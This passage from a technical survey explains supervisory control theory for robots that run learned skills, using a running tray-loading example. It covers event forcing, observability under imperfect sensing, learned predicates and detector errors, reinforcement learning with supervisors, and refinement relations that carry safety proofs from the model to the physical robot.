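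Forcing can also let a supervisor allow more in ordinary operation. In one of Reniers and Cai's examples, two machines work in line and at most one finished part may wait between them. The classical supervisor keeps the first machine idle while a part is waiting, much as the tray supervisor refuses LOAD. A supervisor that can force the second machine to start can let the first one run while a part waits and the second machine is idle, because it can clear that part before the next one arrives. Reniers and Cai worked out the forcing supervisors for this example by hand.

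Researchers studied forced events as early as 1987, and timed versions of supervisory control have long used forcible events to act before the clock advances. *Modular Control of Discrete Event System for Modeling and Mitigating Power System* (2025) applies forcing to electricity grids, where a supervisor disconnects some customers before an overloaded line trips. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) extends forcing to supervisors that cannot observe every event.

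### A stop takes time and distance

In the theory, a forced event happens before anything else can. A real arm has to brake. Let the arm move at speed $v$ and brake at rate $a$, let the sensor and computer need time $t_r$ to react, and let the hand move toward the arm at speed $v_h$. By the time the arm is still, the gap between them has shrunk by

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right).$$

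For an arm moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and a hand approaching at 2 m/s, this distance is 0.8 metres. The event "hand enters" therefore has to occur while the hand is more than 0.8 metres from the arm. A sensor that only detects the hand at 0.5 metres reports it too late, even though the automaton would be the same with either sensor.

A more careful model separates the stop command, which the supervisor can force, from the standstill, which follows after a braking state. If "contact" can occur during braking, pruning deletes the braking state, then $H_k$, then $L_k$, and the supervisor must again refuse LOAD. The designer can leave "contact" out of the braking state only after establishing that the sensor's range exceeds the distance above, which is a fact about the hardware that the synthesis algorithm can't check.

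### Where one skill ends and the next begins

An interrupt also leaves the robot in a new physical state. The event "resume" works only if LOAD can start with the arm halfway to the tray and the part already in the gripper. If LOAD was trained only from its home position, it may not be able to do this, and the designer would then need a separate skill to return the arm safely. Every way a skill can end, including an interrupt, leads to a set of possible physical states, and the supervisor needs information about which skills can start from that set.

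Let $T$ be the exit set of one skill and $I$ the entry set of another. The supervisor can make this decision from the outcome alone in two cases:

$$T \subseteq I \quad\text{(the next skill may start)}, \qquad T \cap I = \emptyset \quad\text{(it may not)}.$$

If $T$ and $I$ only partly overlap, the same outcome sometimes leaves the robot ready for the next skill and sometimes doesn't. Suppose LOAD leaves the part anywhere within 2 cm of the tray's centre, and UNLOAD can handle parts within 1.5 cm of it. If all positions are equally likely, about 44% of successful loads end outside UNLOAD's entry set, even though the supervisor receives "loaded" in every case.

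The supervisor now has no good rule for UNLOAD. If it permits UNLOAD, the policy will often start in states where the model's list of outcomes no longer holds. UNLOAD might then push the part off the tray, although the model lists only "unloaded" and "missed". If the supervisor refuses UNLOAD, the tray stays full and the job cannot finish. The designer can retrain one of the skills until UNLOAD starts only in states where the list holds, or split "loaded" into "loaded near the centre" and "loaded off-centre" and add a skill that nudges the part inward. The split requires a sensor that can reliably distinguish the two cases.

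The comparison also has to cover everything that affects the next skill, such as the open drawers in Wagh and colleagues' kitchen chains. An exit set measured by running one skill alone in a tidy scene would leave out those drawers.

### Where the symbols come from

Designers have traditionally defined the symbols by hand. For example, "tray full" might mean that a light sensor under the tray detects no light. Such definitions are easy to inspect, but they suit learned skills poorly, because training determines a skill's real entry set and nobody writes that set down.

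In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2021), Pacheck, James and colleagues obtained symbols from sensor data about the robot's skills, including raw images. For each outcome of a skill, their method finds which measured variables the skill changed and fits a probability distribution to their values afterwards. Each symbol stands for the region within five standard deviations of the mean. If two outcomes produce statistically indistinguishable data, the method merges their symbols. It also learns a classifier for each skill's entry set.

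The method lets a skill start only if the region for the current combination of symbols lies entirely inside the skill's entry set. If the region only partly overlaps the entry set, the method refuses to start the skill, which is safe but may make a task impossible. When a skill has several possible outcomes, the synthesis tool assumes that an adversary picks the worst one, so the strategy has to work for all of them. Pacheck and colleagues ran these strategies on a Baxter robot that moved blocks and pushed plates, and on a Kinova arm that handled vials.

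If no strategy exists, their system suggests repairs, such as adding a new skill, widening an existing skill's entry set, or removing one of its outcomes. If parts can fall from the tray to the floor, a skill like RECOVER would be a useful suggestion. The user still has to build or train that skill.

The logical guarantee assumes that the fitted regions are right. If a variable follows a Gaussian distribution with the estimated mean and standard deviation, fewer than one outcome in a million falls more than five standard deviations from the mean. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality ensures only that at most 4% do. A sample of ordinary runs may also contain no example of a rare failure, so the model will have no symbol for it.

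A newer approach trains the skill to report on itself. Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, introduced Predicate-Action Skills, or PACTS. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the door is open". From the current observation $\mathbf{o}$, one network generates both a short sequence of actions $\mathbf{x}$ and a sequence $\mathbf{z}$ of values between 0 and 1 for how likely each predicate is to hold as the actions unfold:

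$$(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{z}) \sim p(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{o}).$$

The system generates actions and predicate values together because the same scene may allow several ways to act, with different results, and separate networks could choose one way and predict the result of another. During a run, the robot carries out the first action or the first few, observes the scene again and generates new actions and predicate values. The system treats any predicate value above 0.5 as true. When the predicates match the skill's intended effects, or another stopping condition applies, a standard planning program chooses the next skill.

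Quartey and colleagues first tested single networks on whole tasks. In a two-dimensional simulation, the robot had to press a button to open a barrier and then push two blocks into place. Across four network designs, PACTS predicted the predicates with 92–94% accuracy, compared with 75–89% for the alternatives. It also achieved the highest average reward in each design. On two simulated kitchen tasks, with 200 demonstrations each, PACTS predicted the predicates more accurately in only two of the four designs, and a network that generated only actions achieved more reward than PACTS in three. Each reward figure comes from only seven runs per task, so small differences mean little.

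The team then split the demonstrations into separate skills and let the planner combine them. In one simulated run, the plan was to open the barrier and then align a block. The barrier was closed again while the robot was pushing. The predicted predicates changed, so the planner inserted the opening skill again, and the robot reached the goal. On a physical robot, the team trained one skill for each of four coloured cubes, using demonstrations in which all four were packed. The robot could then pack a chosen subset, such as only the red and yellow cubes. These runs show that the interface works, but they don't provide a success rate for composed tasks.

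PACTS could supply a supervisor with outcome events, but those events would come from the network's own predictions. After each action, the planner relies on predicates that the network predicted before the robot observed the result, although the next prediction does use the new observation. Quartey's thesis, which includes this work, cautions that the values need not be calibrated probabilities and that a predicted effect is not an independent measurement of success. In an unfamiliar scene, the same network could both act badly and predict success. People still supply the list of predicates and the planner's rules for when each skill applies and what it achieves.

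### Supervisors for agents that learn by trial and error

Other work combines supervisory control directly with reinforcement learning, usually by having the supervisor check every action. In *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022) believed they were the first to connect the two fields. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state. At every step, the supervisor removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The agent keeps a separate table for each combination of automaton states, so its choice in a given square can depend on what it has done before.

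The link lets a designer test a specification for controllability before training starts. Raman and colleagues give the example of two robots that share a buffer with room for one item. The first robot has to deliver each item within five steps of picking it up. If it picks one up while the buffer is full and the second robot then breaks down, the buffer may stay full past the deadline. The least restrictive version of the rule that a supervisor can enforce makes the first robot wait for an empty buffer before it picks anything up.

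Their experiment used a single robot in a small grid. The robot had to collect three items in order and return to its starting square without making any U-turns. While carrying all three, it could drop the first, and the supervisor could not prevent this. The robot then had to put down the other two and pick up all three again in order. Training took 500,000 episodes of up to 60 steps each. Near the end of training, with a little random exploration still on, the robot completed about 95% of episodes. With exploration off, it completed the task optimally every time. The method uses marked states to flag violations, so it enforces safety but does not provide the usual nonblocking guarantee.

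Blocking actions can also prevent an agent from learning their values. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) shows that learning can still find the values of the unrestricted problem if and only if, for every non-goal state $s$ and every action $a$, some permitted sequence reaches $s$ and may continue with $a$. On a four-by-four grid, a ban on two consecutive moves to the right meets this condition. The agent can't move right from a square it has just entered by moving right, but it can enter the same square from below and then move right. A rule that permits a move to the right only immediately after a move down doesn't meet it, because no downward move leads into the top row.

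The test needs a known environment where every action has a predictable result. It also covers only learning, not later use. A supervisor that remains in place after training can still make the best policy for the unrestricted problem worse, because that policy may call for a forbidden move. Chen also notes that the supervisor may leave the agent with no permitted action, in which case the episode ends early without breaking the specification.

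Dony (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for State Avoidance in Discrete Event Systems*, used a penalty instead of a hard block. The system has three ordinary states and one to avoid, and the agent chooses which events to permit. It loses 1,000 points if it enters the bad state. After 10,000 episodes, the agent had learned a value of −628 for permitting the dangerous event and 0 for refusing it. In a later version with uncertainty about the current state and rewards for useful moves, the values were 59 for permitting and 68 for refusing, so the agent still preferred to refuse, but by a much smaller margin. The agent had to enter the bad state during training to learn the penalty, whereas the pruning algorithm would rule out the dangerous event without training.

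The examples in these studies are much simpler than robots that run large neural policies. They use small grids or a handful of states, a few discrete actions and tables of values, and Dony leaves deep learning to future work. A network that turns camera images into joint movements has no comparable list of states to put in a table. PACTS uses neural skills and a physical robot, but it has a planner instead of a synthesised supervisor and no theorem about the combined system. A supervisor that can block a neural skill only at its start doesn't need a list of the skill's internal states, provided it receives a correct report of how the skill ended.

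## Observability: telling success from failure

So far, the tray supervisor has received a correct report of every outcome. A real robot may make the same movements whether its gripper has picked up the part or closed on nothing. If the robot then reports only that UNLOAD has ended, the supervisor must decide whether to allow the next LOAD without knowing whether the tray is empty.

### What reaches the supervisor

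Ramadge and Wonham describe limited sensing with a function $P$, which they call a projection or mask, that maps each event to the symbol the supervisor receives, or to nothing. $P$ can erase an event, such as a part sliding off the tray unnoticed, or merge events, as when the supervisor receives "UNLOAD ended" for both "unloaded" and "missed". $P$ applies to a sequence one event at a time. If $P(s) = P(s')$, the supervisor can't distinguish the sequences $s$ and $s'$, so it has to make the same decision after both.

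Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, introduced the condition that makes this possible. A language $K$ is observable if, for all lookalike sequences $s$ and $s'$ in $\overline{K}$ and every controllable event $\sigma$,

$$s\sigma \in \overline{K} \ \text{ and } \ s'\sigma \in L \;\implies\; s'\sigma \in \overline{K}.$$

If $K$ permits an event after one sequence, and the plant can produce the same event after another sequence that looks the same to the supervisor, $K$ must permit it there too. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) states the condition the other way round: if the supervisor has to refuse an event after one sequence, $K$ may not contain that event after any sequence that looks the same. Uncontrollable events need no separate treatment, because controllability already covers them.

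A supervisor that produces exactly the sequences in $\overline{K}$ exists if and only if $K$ is controllable and observable. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, credits an equivalent theorem to a 1986 memorandum by Cieslak, Desclaux, Fawaz and Varaiya.

### The tray with unseen outcomes

Let $K$ be the behaviour that the nine-state tray supervisor allowed when it could see everything. Now merge "unloaded" and "missed" into "UNLOAD ended", and compare these two sequences:

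- $s$ = *start LOAD, loaded, start UNLOAD, unloaded*
- $s'$ = *start LOAD, loaded, start UNLOAD, missed*

Theiterations $s$ and $s'$ look the same to the supervisor. $K$ permits *start LOAD* after $s$, because the tray is empty, but not after $s'$, because the tray is still full. The plant can produce *start LOAD* in both cases, so $K$ is controllable but not observable.

Restricting the system to a smaller behaviour doesn't help. After "UNLOAD ended", the robot may be in $E_1$ (tray empty, one part through) or $F_0$ (tray full, none through). A safe supervisor has to refuse LOAD in both states because LOAD would be unsafe in $F_0$. It can permit UNLOAD, but in $E_1$ there is nothing to unload, so no permitted skill can start. The supervisor is therefore safe but blocking, and it can never permit a second LOAD.

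A light sensor under the tray solves this. Suppose that after every UNLOAD, and before another skill can start, the sensor produces "reads empty" or "reads full", and that it is never wrong. The plant gains a short waiting state for each case: $A_k$, in which UNLOAD has ended with the tray empty, and $B_k$, in which it has ended with the tray full. For the first part, the supervisor then works as follows:

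| Last symbol received | Possible states | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | $E_0$ | permit LOAD |
| start LOAD | $L_0$ | wait |
| loaded | $F_0$ | permit UNLOAD, refuse LOAD |
| start UNLOAD | $U_0$ | wait |
| UNLOAD ended | $A_0$ or $B_0$ | wait for the reading |
| reads empty | $E_1$ | permit LOAD |
| reads full | $F_0$ | permit UNLOAD, refuse LOAD |

Two states are still possible after "UNLOAD ended", but no skill can start in either, so the supervisor has nothing to decide yet. Only one state remains by the time it has to decide, so the behaviour is observable and the supervisor can follow the same rule as before.

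Observability only requires the supervisor to distinguish histories that call for different decisions, so the sensor doesn't have to identify the cause of a failure. UNLOAD might miss because the part was slippery or because the camera misjudged its position, and the supervisor can treat both failures as one event if they leave the tray in the same condition.

An assumption about how a skill fails can sometimes replace the sensor. Suppose again that UNLOAD never misses more than twice in a row, and that running it on an empty tray is harmless. Three UNLOADs then guarantee an empty tray, so the supervisor can permit LOAD without an outcome report. The job always takes 16 events, which is also the worst case with full reports under the same assumption. If UNLOAD misses three times in a row, the supervisor permits LOAD on a full tray.

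### Tracking every possible state

The middle column of the table is a state estimate, meaning the set of all states consistent with what the supervisor has received. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems*, define the two operations that update it. Let $q$ be the current estimate. When a symbol $\sigma$ arrives, the supervisor moves each state in $q$ along $\sigma$ and drops the states where $\sigma$ was impossible. This gives the observable reach $OR_\sigma(q)$. The supervisor then chooses a set $\gamma$ of events to permit and adds every state that the plant can reach through unobservable events in $\gamma$, which gives the unobservable reach:

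$$q' = UR_\gamma\big(OR_\sigma(q)\big).$$

(If $P$ maps several events to $\sigma$, the first step follows all of them.) The supervisor permits a controllable event only if it is safe in every state of the estimate.

The set $\gamma$ appears in the formula because the supervisor's decisions affect its later state estimates. If the supervisor refuses an unobservable event, it can rule out the states that event would have led to. If it permits the event, those states join the estimate, and the supervisor may then have to refuse another event. Cui and colleagues use this connection to build supervisors that restrict a system so that an observer can predict critical states in advance, or so that an intruder can't.

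### Why there may be no best supervisor

If the supervisor can observe every event, the designer can always take the union of all acceptable behaviours to get the most permissive one. This can fail when some events are hidden, because a union of observable behaviours may not itself be observable.

Suppose a robot works in a closed cell. The supervisor can lock the door, but no sensor detects whether a person has come in, so the event "person enters" is controllable but unobservable. A skill called SWEEP moves the arm through the whole cell, and the designer forbids it while a person is inside. For simplicity, nobody leaves once inside, and the supervisor locks the door as soon as SWEEP starts.

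There are two sensible supervisors. One keeps the door locked and permits SWEEP, which gives $K_1 = \{\varepsilon, \textit{start SWEEP}\}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the empty sequence. The other leaves the door unlocked and refuses SWEEP, which gives $K_2 = \{\varepsilon, \textit{person enters}\}$. Each is safe, and neither permits everything the other does. No supervisor can enforce their union, which permits SWEEP at the start but not after "person enters", because it cannot distinguish those two situations without a door sensor. With one, it could permit both events at the start and block one as soon as the other occurred.

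Yin and Lafortune's *On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems* describes this as the general situation, where there may be several supervisors that can't be made more permissive but no single best one. The paper gives a method for checking whether a supervisor is one of these. The designer has to choose between them, since the theory can't determine whether access or sweeping matters more.

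Designers who want one answer can require a stronger property, normality:

$$\overline{K} = L \cap P^{-1}\big(P(\overline{K})\big).$$

Here $P^{-1}(P(\overline{K}))$ contains every sequence that looks like one in $\overline{K}$. So if a normal language contains a sequence, it also contains every lookalike that the plant can produce. Unions preserve this property, so a largest controllable and normal language always exists, though it may be empty.

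The drawback is that the supervisor may never refuse an event it can't see, because the sequences before and after such an event look the same to it. In the cell, it would have to leave the door unlocked and refuse SWEEP forever. The effect is milder in Ramadge and Wonham's own example, where two vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections and detectors cover only some of the junctions. The designer forbids the vehicles from sharing a section. The largest normal solution has 26 states, compared with 30 for the specification. It keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section, and leaves one of the stoplights unused.

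*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* offers a compromise. Ordinary observability compares only the lookalikes in $K$. Cai, Zhang and Wonham fix a larger language in advance and compare all the lookalikes in it, whichever part of the specification they are testing. Unions preserve this condition, and it still lets a supervisor disable unobservable events. In their vehicle examples, it permitted strictly more behavior than normality. Relative observability doesn't help in the cell if the fixed language includes "person enters", so the designer first has to decide that the door will stay locked and remove that event from the specification.

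### The cost of not seeing

A plant with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ possible state estimates. For the twelve-state tray that is 4,095, though only a handful ever arise. Tsitsiklis showed that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. In his construction, the plant makes a hidden choice and then produces $n$ visible bits, only one of which reveals the choice. The supervisor can identify that bit only after the last one has appeared, and must then use it to determine which of two events to refuse. It must therefore store all $n$ bits, which takes at least $2^n$ states, although the plant has only about $n^2$. For 20 bits, that is more than a million supervisor states.

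Checking whether a supervisor can enforce one exact behaviour is still easy, and Tsitsiklis gave an algorithm that does it in time polynomial in the number of states. Designers usually want something less specific, such as any supervisor that is safe and never gets stuck. Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether such a supervisor exists is PSPACE-hard, even if the only requirement is that the system never get stuck. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no efficient method is known for them. A supervisor that only has to be safe can refuse any action it is unsure about, but one that must also avoid getting stuck has to plan what it will be able to find out.

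### Forcing a stop without seeing the reason

Limited sensing also affects supervisors that can force events. In the earlier hand example, the supervisor stopped the arm when it received "hand enters". If no sensor reports the hand, the supervisor can't distinguish *start LOAD* from *start LOAD, hand enters*, so it has to stop the arm in both cases or in neither. (The model must now allow "stop" with no hand inside, because the command works either way.) Always stopping the arm is safe, but LOAD never finishes.

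*Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, by Yin Tong and Kai Cai, gives the exact condition for this kind of control, which they call forcing consistency. For each observation $w$ there must be a single set $F_w$ of forcible events that works after every sequence $s$ in $\overline{K}$ that produces $w$:

- if the plant can produce any event in $F_w$ after $s$, then $K$ permits exactly the events in $F_w$ that are possible there;
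- if it can't, then $K$ permits everything the plant can do after $s$.

Tong and Cai proved that a forcing supervisor for $K$ exists if and only if $K$ meets this condition. In the example of the tray with an unseen hand, $K$ does not meet it. $F_w$ must contain "stop" because of the hand, but $K$ also permits "loaded" when there is no hand, and forcing a stop would prevent that.

Unions don't preserve forcing consistency, so there may again be several supervisors that can't be improved. Intersections don't preserve it either, even when the supervisor sees every event. For example, one requirement may force the arm to retreat left and another to retreat right. Each is achievable alone, but no forced event satisfies both. Separately built forcing supervisors can therefore conflict, unlike supervisors that only disable events.

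Tong and Cai's supervisor can force events but cannot block them. A robot usually needs both, for example to block LOAD when the tray is full and to force the arm to stop when a hand is in the way. Tong and Cai leave combining the two to future work.

### Reports that arrive late or not at all

In the examples so far, each symbol has reached the supervisor immediately. But a vision model may need several seconds to judge an outcome, and a wireless network may drop the message. With the tray, a delay only slows the task, because the supervisor can wait and nothing changes in the meantime. If a second robot also uses the tray, "reads empty" may be out of date by the time the supervisor receives it.

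*Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter version of observability for a supervisor whose latest decision stays in force while further uncontrollable events occur. If an event would violate the specification after one series of these uncontrollable events, the specification must not require it after any other such series, even one that follows a different history that looks the same to the supervisor. The tray fails this test even with perfect outcome reports. If the supervisor permits LOAD when UNLOAD starts, the permission is still in force when the outcome occurs, which is right after "unloaded" but wrong after "missed". A simple remedy is to make every permission lapse at the next event, so that LOAD needs a new one after UNLOAD ends.

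The running time of the stricter test grows with the sixth power of the number of states in the specification and the square of the number in the plant, so it takes about $10^{24}$ steps if each has a thousand states. Coordinating several supervisors can be even harder. Zhu and colleagues report that when two controllers exchange messages with no limit on the delay, no algorithm can decide in general whether suitable controllers exist.

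*Online State Estimation for Supervisor Synthesis in Discrete-Event Systems* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2022) handles both delays and losses for a single supervisor. It assumes that messages arrive in order, with fixed limits on how many events can occur before a delayed message arrives and how many messages in a row can be lost. The same limits apply to commands sent to the robot. One history can then produce several different observations, and the supervisor may react differently to each.

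Their estimate therefore tracks the possible states of the plant, the reports that may still be in transit, how long each has been delayed, how many messages in a row may have been lost, and which command the robot is following. Most earlier methods left out the effect of the supervisor's own commands, so their estimates included states that the supervisor had made unreachable. A supervisor with a more accurate estimate can permit more actions and still be safe.

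Lost messages also make it risky to treat silence as success. Suppose UNLOAD sends an alarm when it misses and nothing when it succeeds. If the alarm can get lost, the tray could be empty or full when no alarm arrives, so the supervisor has to refuse LOAD. The supervisor avoids this problem if it waits for a report that the tray is empty. If at most two messages in a row can get lost, it may need to request the reading three times, but it can act once "reads empty" arrives.

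### When the detector is wrong

A learned detector can also send the wrong symbol. *Discrete event control under nondeterministic partial observation* (2009) addresses sensors that fail in harsh environments such as nuclear plants. It replaces the single symbol for each event with a set of symbols, any of which may arrive. The same idea applies to a neural network that looks at the tray after UNLOAD and answers "looks empty" or "looks full":

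| Possible mistakes | States after "looks empty" | States after "looks full" | Can LOAD run again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $E_1$ | $F_0$ | yes |
| calls an empty tray full | $E_1$ | $E_1$ or $F_0$ | yes, after "looks empty" |
| calls a full tray empty | $E_1$ or $F_0$ | $F_0$ | no |
| both | $E_1$ or $F_0$ | $E_1$ or $F_0$ | no |

If the detector sometimes reports an empty tray as full, the supervisor can request another reading, and the system remains nonblocking as long as a correct reading is still possible. But if the detector *ever* reports a full tray as empty, the supervisor can't rely on an "empty" reading, the only one that would let it permit LOAD. A detector that makes this mistake once in a million readings is as useless to the synthesis algorithm as no detector, because, as with dropped parts, the algorithm doesn't consider how often the error occurs.

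A designer can raise the threshold for "looks empty" until the dangerous mistake becomes rare, but this causes more false alarms. The detector can also output "unsure", which leaves both states possible and triggers another look. Both measures depend on the network being less confident when it is wrong, and an overconfident network will pass a high threshold with a wrong answer. Looking again may not help if the gripper hides the part from the camera, because ten more images from the same position will probably give the same wrong answer.

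The designer usually assumes in the model that the detector never reports a full tray as empty, and the algorithm then returns a supervisor. The theorem holds only while the detector makes no such mistake. Estimating how often these mistakes cause collisions requires a probabilistic analysis.

### How accurate learned detectors are

Wagh and colleagues' stall detector and Quartey and colleagues' self-reporting skills both make mistakes too often to ignore. Learned predicates also produced errors in a test on photographs of real robots, and general vision-language models produced many more. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that judges from one image whether a scene breaks a safety rule. An existing vision network first locates the objects. A small trained network then estimates how likely it is that each predicate,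 such as "the robot is holding scissors" or "the scissors are close to a person", is true. Hand-written rules combine these values into a verdict. The team can train the predicates using only labels for whether a scene satisfied a rule, because the training signal passes back through the rules to the network.

Across all seven tasks, the system judged 92% of scenes correctly. The two vision-language models, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-VL2, scored 55% and 44%. Putting the safety rules into the prompt left Qwen3.5 at 55% and raised DeepSeek-VL2 only to 48%. Guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no question with equally common answers. Both models are small, with 9 and 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may do much better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using such a model to decide whether a skill has finished, as Rui and colleagues' household robot did.

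Ordinary image classifiers trained separately for each task scored between 79% and 98%, so much of the gap may come from training on the task rather than from the symbolic rules. The rules have another advantage for a supervisor, because an engineer can see which predicates led to a verdict and check them separately.

These figures measure whether a still scene is safe, which isn't quite the same as whether a skill has succeeded. A single image can't show that a part is slipping, and Ye and colleagues say their system doesn't yet handle motion. They also note that if the first network fails to locate an object, the rest of the system has no information about it. On the tray, that would be the dangerous mistake, because a missed part produces the same evidence as an empty tray.

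## When the robot departs from the symbolic model

Even with perfect detectors, the tray supervisor's guarantee is a theorem about a twelve-state automaton. The physical robot has joint angles and velocities, and parts can lie anywhere. The designer has to show that the automaton describes the robot correctly before concluding anything about the robot.

### Carrying the proof over

Let $x$ be the complete physical state of the robot and its surroundings, and $q$ a state of the plant model. Write $x \sim q$, or "$x$ matches $q$", if $q$ correctly describes $x$. For example, every physical state in which the robot is idle, the tray is empty and no part has passed through matches $E_0$. Assume that the supervisor receives every event correctly, and that each event leads from a model state to only one next state, as on the tray. The supervisor can then track $q$ exactly. A safety proof about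 the model carries over to the robot under four conditions:

1. Every physical state in which the robot may begin matches the model's initial state.
2. Every physical change has a counterpart in the model. If $x \sim q$ and a permitted event $\sigma$ takes the robot to $x'$, then $\sigma$ leads from $q$ to a model state $q'$ with $x' \sim q'$. Between events, the physical state continues to match $q$.
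3. Every physical state that matches a safe model state is physically safe.
4. No skill starts unless the supervisor has permitted it.

If the supervised model never reaches a forbidden state, the robot is safe at every moment. The proof shows by induction on the number of events so far that the physical state always matches some state the supervised model can reach.

Before the first event, the claim follows from conditions 1 and 2. Suppose it holds after $n$ events, with $x \sim q$, and the next event is $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is the start of a skill, the supervisor permitted it, by condition 4. If $\sigma$ is uncontrollable, the supervisor always permits it. In both cases, condition 2 gives a model state $q'$ that matches the new physical state, and the supervised model can reach $q'$ because the supervisor permitted $\sigma$. The claim therefore holds after $n+1$ events. Every state that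 the supervised model can reach is safe, so the physical state is also safe, by condition 3.

The proof needs all four conditions. On the tray, dropping any one of them can lead to harm:

| Dropped condition | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody left a part on the tray overnight, so the first LOAD puts another on top of it. |
| 2 | A worker puts a part on the empty tray by hand, which is not an event in the model, and the supervisor then permits LOAD. |
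| 3 | "One part on the tray" includes a part balanced on the rim, which falls on somebody's foot. |
| 4 | A technician starts LOAD from a test console while the tray is full. |

These conditions carry safety over to the robot, but not nonblocking. They require the model to contain everything the robot can do, but the model may also contain behavior the robot can't produce. If the gripper is too wide for the part, UNLOAD will miss every time. The model includes "missed", so condition 2 holds, but the robot can never follow the path to $E_2$ that makes the model nonblocking. To guarantee nonblocking as well, the designer would have to show that the robot can always physically complete some path to a marked state.

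### Refinement relations

Control theorists study such conditions as relations between two systems. In a simulation relation, every step of one system has a matching step in the other, much as in condition 2. A bisimulation requires matching steps in both directions, and an approximate bisimulation allows a small error in the match.

In *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, Pola and Tabuada (2007) gave an example showing that approximate bisimulation isn't suitable for designing controllers when there are disturbances. Approximate bisimulation treats all inputs alike, although the controller chooses some and the environment chooses the others. Pola and Tabuada replaced it with an alternating version, building on work by Alur and coworkers. Roughly, this version requires that for every choice the controller can make in one system, there is a choice in the other that keeps the two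 matched whatever the disturbances do.

A feedback refinement relation is a special case that suits symbolic controllers. The definition in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) uses a map $H$ from physical states to symbols. Let $U(\cdot)$ be the set of inputs available in a state and $\delta(\cdot,u)$ the set of states that input $u$ may lead to. For every physical state $x$ with symbol $q = H(x)$,

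$$U_{\text{model}}(q) \subseteq U_{\text{robot}}(x), \qquad H\big(\delta_{\text{robot}}(x,u)\big) \subseteq \delta_{\text{model}}(q,u) \ \text{ for all } u \in U_{\text{model}}(q).$$

The first part requires the robot to be able to carry out every input the model allows. This requirement fails if LOAD sometimes leaves the part outside UNLOAD's entry set. The second part, like condition 2, requires the model to include every physical result of an input.

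The same input $u$ appears on both sides, so a controller can choose it from the symbol alone. *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) uses these relations because they make it particularly easy to turn a controller for the model into one for the physical system. *Barrier Function-based Distributed Symbolic Controller for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) uses a more general version, in which one physical state may match several symbols.

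Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) proved in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* that this kind of relation is necessary as well as sufficient. If *every* controller that works with the model also works with the physical system, and produces no behaviour there that the model lacks, then a feedback refinement relation must link the two systems. A designer who has already chosen one supervisor needs only a weaker condition, because the model can safely omit transitions from states that this supervisor never lets the robot enter.

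Some relations allow the model to be slightly inaccurate. *Symbolic Self-triggered Control of Continuous-time Non-deterministic Systems without Stability Assumptions* (2020) lets the physical state differ from its model state by up to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 cm, a designer can restore safety by widening every forbidden region by 2 cm on every side before synthesis.

Whether a sufficiently accurate finite model exists depends on the system. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, proved that every "incrementally globally asymptotically stable" system has one, to any precision chosen in advance. In such a system, two runs with the same inputs converge even if they start in different states. A grasp may lack this property, because two nearly identical approaches can end differently, one with the part in the gripper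 and the other with it on the floor. The proof also applies to systems with known equations of motion, which a designer seldom has for a neural network acting on camera images in a cluttered room. For learned skills, condition 2 is therefore usually an assumption supported by tests.

### Three kinds of imperfection

Whether an imperfect skill affects the theorem depends on which outcomes the model includes. If UNLOAD misses, the model is still correct. The supervisor already allows for "missed", so the theorem holds however often the skill misses.

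If UNLOAD drops a part and the model doesn't include that outcome, condition 2 fails at that moment. The theorem covers the run only until the drop. The robot may well remain safe afterward, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect that.

A skill can also cause harm while it runs and still end as the model predicts. Suppose LOAD swings the part into a bystander and then places it on the tray. The supervisor receives *start LOAD, loaded*, which the model permits, so its log records no fault. If $L_0$ matches every physical state in which LOAD is running, condition 3 fails because some of those states are unsafe. Redefining $L_0$ to match only the safe ones makes condition 2 fail instead. As with the hand in the workspace, a supervisor that acts only at skill starts would have to refuse LOAD altogether. Runtime assurance would have to filter the motion itself.

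### Which missing transitions a supervisor can tolerate

Some outcomes missing from the model are more dangerous than others. Suppose LOAD reports "loaded" although the part has fallen into a bin beside the tray. The supervisor then blocks LOAD and permits UNLOAD, which cannot start on an empty tray, so the robot is stuck but safe. A false "unloaded" report is worse, because the supervisor then permits LOAD on a full tray.

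Discrete robustness describes which deviations from the plant model a supervisor tolerates. If $R$ is the set of transitions in the model, a deviation is a set $d$ of extra transitions, and the altered plant has the transitions $R \cup d$. The supervisor tolerates $d$ if the altered plant, under the same supervisor, still meets the safety requirement. Extra transitions only add behaviour, so a supervisor that tolerates a set also tolerates all its subsets. The analysis therefore only has to list the tolerated sets that are not contained in a larger tolerated set.

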